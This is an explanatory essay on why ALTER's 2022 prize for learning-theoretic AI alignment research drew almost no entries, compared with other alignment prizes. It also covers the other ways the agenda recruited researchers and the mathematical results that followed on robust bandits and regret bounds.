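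When the organisers ended the AI Alignment Prize, people who had followed it discussed why participation had fallen. One organiser thought the novelty had worn off and that neither the money nor the prestige had been large. A participant suggested that many people who tried the first round were discouraged because the winning entries seemed more polished than anything they could produce. A reader had stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway.

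ALTER's prize may have had the second problem from the start. Its four example results showed entrants how good an entry had to be, but all four came from the two people who had developed the theory. A capable graduate student comparing a half-finished idea with the bridge transform might easily have decided not to enter.

In the same discussion, an organiser concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards and that paying people to study and to mentor others might work better than a competition. Another commenter argued that promising researchers who must learn a subject before competing will do so only if they expect the prizes to continue, and that it may take more than a year of prizes to convince them. On this view, ALTER's long deadline was useful, but people had little reason to begin years of preparation for a single contest with no commitment to a second.

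### Two exact problems

*Matrix completion prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a contest with a much narrower task. ARC, which does theoretical research on alignment, offered a prize in 2023 for two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers.

Multiplying a matrix *A* by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) gives a square matrix *AA*ᵀ. For any list of numbers *v*, the quantity *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v* is the squared length of *A*ᵀ*v*, so it cannot be negative. Someone who knows only some entries of *AA*ᵀ should ideally fill in the others so that this quantity is never negative for any *v*.

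For example, suppose that part of a three-by-three matrix is missing:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| **Row 2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Row 3** | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

Both missing entries must be the same number, because *AA*ᵀ is symmetric. That number can't be zero, because the quantity would then be negative (−4.6) when *v* is (2, −3, 2). With 0.81, the quantity is 1.88 for the same *v*, and any number from 0.62 to 1 works for every *v*.

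The hard part is doing this quickly for very large matrices. ARC wanted the computing time to grow only with the logarithm of the precision. Reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million would then roughly double that part of the computing time. If the time were proportional to the precision, the same change would multiply it by a thousand.

Nobody solved either problem completely, but ARC considered several submissions useful. It paid Elad Hazan 500 dollars for solving a related problem and pointing out a relevant paper. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos received 500 dollars for an analysis they had posted as a comment. Shalev Ben-David received the same amount for showing that the task could be reduced to computing the gamma-2 norm, a known mathematical quantity.

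ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It guessed that an algorithm with a slower, polynomial dependence on the precision might exist, but that even this would be hard to find. It therefore expected to relax the requirement so that its method would have to guarantee a non-negative estimate only for a particular *v*, given a proof that the true value is non-negative there, rather than for every *v* at once. ARC had already made a similar change elsewhere in its research because of a separate theorem by Eric Neyman.

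ARC's contest had no winner, but several people had tried the same problem, and their failure to solve it was evidence that it was difficult. ALTER's contest gives no comparable evidence about the grain-of-truth problem or regret with traps, because it had so few entries that it is quite possible nobody made a serious attempt at either.

### Separating the explanations

| Contest | What it asked for | Participation | Money awarded |
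|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | Work on alignment in general | Over 40 entries | $15,000 among six winners |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | Work on alignment in general | 12 participants | $7,500 to Kosoy, and an award to one other winner |
| ARC's matrix prize | Solutions to two exact problems | "A number of" useful submissions | Three awards of $500 |
| ALTER's prize | A substantial theorem or definition on one of eight topics | One entry | None |

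These figures make it unlikely that ALTER simply offered too little money or time. Its prize was more than six times what Kosoy received in 2018 and a hundred times each of ARC's awards. The first round of the AI Alignment Prize was open for less than two months. Austin similarly says in a comment on OscarD's essay that some book-review contests have been very good at finding talented writers, while much better-paid essay prizes produced less impressive work.

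The comparison cannot separate the effects of the preparation ALTER required from those of its award design. The AI Alignment Prize had an easier subject, lower entry requirements and several winners, and any of these could explain why more people took part. ARC's problems were precise, but ARC also offered money for comments and useful references, so it is impossible to tell how many people would have written in if it had paid only for complete solutions.

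Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell sharply while its format stayed much the same, which shows that rules alone do not determine participation. Because ALTER's prize had only one round, its result could partly reflect who happened to be looking for a research problem that year.

A better test would have kept the subject and audience fixed and changed the award, for example by offering a side bounty of 2,000 dollars for settling Kosoy's claim about the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Several attempts at this smaller problem would have suggested that capable people were available but found the main prize too risky. If nobody had tried it, the more likely explanation would have been a shortage of people who knew about the agenda and could work on it.

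## How people joined the agenda by other routes

ALTER and Kosoy also looked for researchers in ways other than a contest. Between 2022 and 2026 they advertised a position, collected the names of interested people, mentored students and hired people whose work they already knew.

### The post that came before the prize

In April 2022, five months before announcing the prize, ALTER advertised for one mathematician. Kosoy explained in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* that a grant from the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program would pay for the post, and that the new researcher could choose freely among the open problems. ALTER filled the post, but FTX collapsed that November and its funding was frozen.

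In its end-of-2022 update, ALTER wrote that it was keeping the unspent FTX money in a separate account, looking for another way to pay the researcher, and funding the prize. ALTER eventually reached a settlement with the FTX estate and returned everything it had not used. By then it had spent or committed about a third of the original grant.

In mid-2023 ALTER listed the appointment under "Challenges and Missteps", writing that its first hire was "not as successful as hoped", but gave no reasons. Funding for the post had become uncertain within months, and one appointment is little evidence of whether advertising is a good way to find researchers. ALTER still decided that Kosoy would interact more with future researchers and give them more guidance, and that it would hire people only once it understood what they planned to work on. It also wanted a research manager but had no money for one.

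The prize was still open at this point, and Kosoy had said that one of its advantages was finding people who could work with minimal guidance. The two plans are compatible if such people are rare, because ALTER might find the few who need little help through a contest and give everyone else a supervisor. But nobody was found through the contest, which left only the supervised route. ALTER's other change was closer to the thinking behind the prize. An employer can judge what someone can do from a contest entry before hiring them, and can learn less from a research plan, though a plan takes the applicant days instead of months.

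### Mentoring, and a job at the end of it

A few months after the contest closed, ALTER reported well over 100 responses to a call for people interested in mathematical AI alignment, and it had begun putting the respondents in touch with one another. The response suggests that far more people were curious about this kind of work than the contest's single entry would indicate. It does not mean that a hundred people could have entered, because responding took little effort and the subject was broader than Kosoy's agenda.

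On 31 October 2023, a month after the prize deadline, Kosoy advertised an agent foundations track at the training programme MATS. She gave its winter 2024 scholars a series of lectures on the agenda and later put the lectures online. MATS scholars wrote the articles on population games, infra-Bayesian logic and haggling, and by 2025 Kosoy could link to five finished projects as examples.

She described the typical project of this size as explaining an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, possibly with proofs of some basic results. This is a much lower standard than the prize's. The failed repairs in the article on infra-Bayesian logic would probably not have qualified for the prize, but they are still useful because other researchers can avoid repeating them.

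Gergely Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford, posted *Non-Unitary Quantum Logic*, written during a MATS research sprint, in February 2023. He had been working with Kosoy for most of that year when a new programme in the United States hired him. The programme was independent of ALTER but supported by it, and its legal home was Ashgro, an organisation that handles money and administration for small projects. Ashgro now also managed money that ALTER had set aside for another researcher.

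While employed there, Szucs published his interpretation of quantum mechanics and taught an introductory course in the spring of 2025. He and his co-organiser Kōshin explained in *Learning Theory Online Course* that applicants had to answer two mathematical questions, one fairly straightforward and one hard. The course cost 200 dollars, but participants got back 25 dollars for each of the six weeks they attended and another 50 for finishing. By mid-2025 Szucs had left to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or alignment. The mentoring had enabled him to extend one of the hardest parts of the theory, but he stayed for only about a year and a half after being hired.

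The US programme also hired Appel in 2024, which gave the agenda another paid researcher. Appel had already written much of infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy and had been one of the prize judges.

### Public money and a separate group

Money from larger funders gradually replaced the lost FTX grant. In mid-2023 ALTER had been promised money from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their contributions and one of them, chosen at random, decides where the pool goes. Later that year it received the Lightspeed grant for learning-theoretic research and $23,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

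In 2024 Kosoy began working on Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ALTER's account at the end of that year, Ashgro holds the contract and ALTER is its subcontractor. ALTER employs Kosoy, who leads the research and manages the team in the United States.

By mid-2025 the team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CoRAL), though ALTER still does some of its administration. According to ALTER's mid-2026 update, CoRAL has funding from AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027. Job applicants can therefore expect more security there than the prize's entrants could in early 2023.

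Kosoy wanted to do more than this money covered. In February 2025 she proposed a three-month mentorship programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. Participants would receive a stipend, weekly video calls with her, a list of projects and a two-week in-person workshop. She expected to accept two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. They would need to have proved original theorems and pass a mathematics test.

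Kosoy soon reported that interest was "modest" and asked what had held people back. One reader had put off deciding until after Szucs's course. Another, Vinayak Pathak, said that applying took a fair amount of time and asked to see the projects first, so Kosoy added nine examples. She later cancelled the programme for lack of funding and referred people who wanted her as a mentor to PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers moving into AI safety from other fields. ALTER reported that she was mentoring one fellow there, Matthias Mayer, in mid-2025.

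Kosoy also tried to raise money for a third CoRAL researcher on Manifund, a website where donors fund proposed projects, but her proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing. She has continued to describe the number of competent researchers as the bottleneck, but these two cases show that money limited how many she could train or employ.

The lukewarm response to the mentorship programme is some evidence that few people have both the mathematics and the wish to spend a summer on this agenda. The programme offered a stipend and supervision, so participants would not have had to risk months of unpaid work on winning a prize. If the prize's all-or-nothing award had been the main thing keeping qualified people away, the programme should have drawn much more interest. The comparison is imperfect, because Kosoy had not settled the programme's funding when she announced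 it, and she didn't publish the number of applicants.

| Route | New people | How long they stayed | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised post, 2022 | One mathematician | ALTER was recruiting again by mid-2023 | None mentioned in ALTER's updates |
| Prize, 2022–23 | The author or authors of one entry | No job resulted | No winning entry |
| MATS, from 2023 | The authors of at least five projects | Szucs went on to a job; ALTER's updates mention no others who did | Articles on logic, population games, haggling and string machines |
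| US programme and CoRAL, from 2023 | Szucs and Pathak | Szucs left by mid-2025; Pathak was at CoRAL in October 2026 | Szucs's article on quantum mechanics and a paper by Pathak and Kosoy |
| PIBBSS, 2025 | Mayer | Not reported | Not reported |

Pathak had asked about the project list, so he was interested in the agenda before he joined CoRAL. It is unclear whether the announcement brought him in.

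### Regret bounds when nature can choose

The papers of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern how quickly an agent with incomplete models can learn, a problem that was already open when the contest began. They call such models "robust" or "imprecise", terms that academic readers are more likely to know than "infra-Bayesian".

In her master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) changed the slot-machine problem so that each machine has a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, instead of fixed odds. On every round an adversary can pick any distribution in the set. The learner does not know the sets, and its regret is the gap between what it earns and the most it could have guaranteed itself had it known them. For a large class of these problems, Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a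 hundred times as many rounds increases regret only about tenfold. Her paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* is based on the thesis. Kosoy saw its main value partly as added confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) developed a more general theory, which Appel presented at the Conference on Learning Theory. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it are less predictable and may react to what it did earlier. The robot's hypotheses can therefore leave part of the people's behaviour unspecified.

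The theory extends the *decision-estimation coefficient*, an existing measure of how hard it is to learn while also getting high reward. Roughly, it is the amount of reward an agent could be losing under hypotheses that its current choices can't distinguish from its best estimate. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act in a way that either gets nearly the maximum reward or gives it new information.

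Two ordinary hypotheses are hard to tell apart when they assign similar probabilities. Incomplete models need an asymmetric test. Suppose one model says that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and another says that it is between 0.3 and 0.7. The wider model allows everything the narrower one does, so no data from the narrower model can rule out the wider one. But a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time would eventually rule out the narrower model.

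There is a gap between Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret, but the bounds are close enough to determine which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow only as fast as time raised to some power less than 1. The learner that achieves the upper bound estimates the world by imitating a prediction market, similar to Kosoy's 2017 forecaster.

They also improved two earlier results. For robust linear bandits, in which the unknown constraints are linear, the bound now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the set of hypotheses instead of its square. For reinforcement learning in repeated episodes, the old bound grew with the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, and the new one grows with the square root. If the number of episodes rises 64-fold, the old bound rises 16-fold and the new one 8-fold. The new bound grows faster with the number of states, however, so it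 is better only after enough episodes.

These results passed review at a leading learning theory conference, so their standing does not depend on opinions within the programme. But Appel and Kosoy did not show that their learner could run in a reasonable time.

### Predicting more than one answer

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction when the learner may give several answers at once. Suppose a passenger is learning where trains go after each station, and under the true rule a train leaving the central station may go north or east. The answer "north or east" is correct, but "north, east or south" is wrong even if the train goes north, because the true rule excludes south. The learner therefore cannot avoid mistakes by listing every destination.

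Kosoy proved that, for any set of hypotheses, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over *N* predictions either stays constant, grows with √*N* or grows in proportion to *N*, apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 predictions, this means a handful, about 100 or thousands of mistakes, depending on the constants. No set of hypotheses has a best guarantee that grows at a rate in between, such as the cube root of *N*.

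She hoped to use this framework for efficient *compositional* learning, in which an agent builds complicated hypotheses from simpler parts. On the forum page announcing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she wrote that her attempts "haven't produced much so far" and that she was more optimistic about other approaches. At the end of 2025, ALTER reported further progress by Kosoy and several others and left the details to CoRAL.

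### A fast learner, with help from an AI model

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak found a special case of the robust linear bandit in which a learner can choose each action in polynomial time while keeping regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds.

Imagine a chemist who sets the amounts of several ingredients and then measures several properties of the mixture. Linear equations connect the amounts to the average properties, but the chemist does not know the equations, and they leave some of the properties free for an adversary to choose. The reward depends on both the amounts and the properties. Kosoy and Pathak's first algorithm works in four steps:

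1. Keep a region, shaped like a stretched ball, of the combinations of amounts and average properties that experience suggests are possible.
2. Choose the amounts with the best worst case inside that region. If some choice of amounts has no combinations in the region at all, try that one first.
3. Make the same mixture *n* times and average the measurements, so that most of the noise cancels out.
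4. If the average falls outside the region, enlarge the region to include it. Then return to the second step.

The region starts small, so the chemist initially underestimates what the adversary can do and is too optimistic. This optimism makes the experiments useful, because either the mixture performs about as well as expected, or the chemist learns something new about the equations and enlarges the region. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log *n* of them can occur.

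A batch that leads to an enlargement may lose an amount proportional to *n*. In any other batch, averaging leaves an error of about 1/√*n* per round. Over *T* rounds, the total regret is therefore roughly *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring logarithms and constants. The best choice of *n* is *T*^(2/3), which makes the regret grow as *T*^(2/3) too.

The better algorithm checks the average after every measurement instead of waiting for a batch to end. It moves on as soon as the average is far enough outside the region, given how many measurements it has. When choosing mixtures, it also penalises outcomes outside the region instead of ignoring them. This reduces regret to about √*T*. Over a million rounds, that means regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000, again ignoring logarithms and constants. No learner can do substantially better, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which regret of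 this order is unavoidable.

Kosoy and Pathak reported in an "AI Disclosure" before their references that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made this improvement, working from notes and observations they had built up over a few months. They had proved most of the weaker *T*^(2/3) bound and the paper's hardness results themselves, using AI to help find relevant literature. Models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the authors' notes, and the authors revised the drafts over several rounds.

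A model contributed to the main theorem of a paper on the agenda. This gives some support to the reviewer who expected automated researchers to make the agenda's well-posed problems more valuable, but Kosoy and Pathak had already chosen the problem, found a workable special case and proved a weaker bound.

The efficient version covers a special case, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak showed that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), or if the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for a learner who knows the true hypothesis. They also constructed an example where finding the best action is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. They call their work a small step towards efficient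 learners for alignment, and it is still a long way from an agent that could learn about the real world.

### ALTER's later prize

ALTER returned to prizes in late 2025 with an annual AI Safety Research Prize, which it runs with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence. This prize is for AI safety research done in Israel, whereas the 2022 contest accepted work from anywhere but only on Kosoy's agenda. Entries were due by 31 December 2025. Three advisers, Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, were to do the final review.

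ALTER says it hopes the prize will make safety research more visible to AI researchers in Israel and to policymakers, a goal that does not depend on a winner taking a job. The prize is annual, so someone who hears about it too late or submits an unfinished idea can try again the next year. By mid-2026 the organisers had chosen the first winner and planned to announce the name at an Israeli AI conference.
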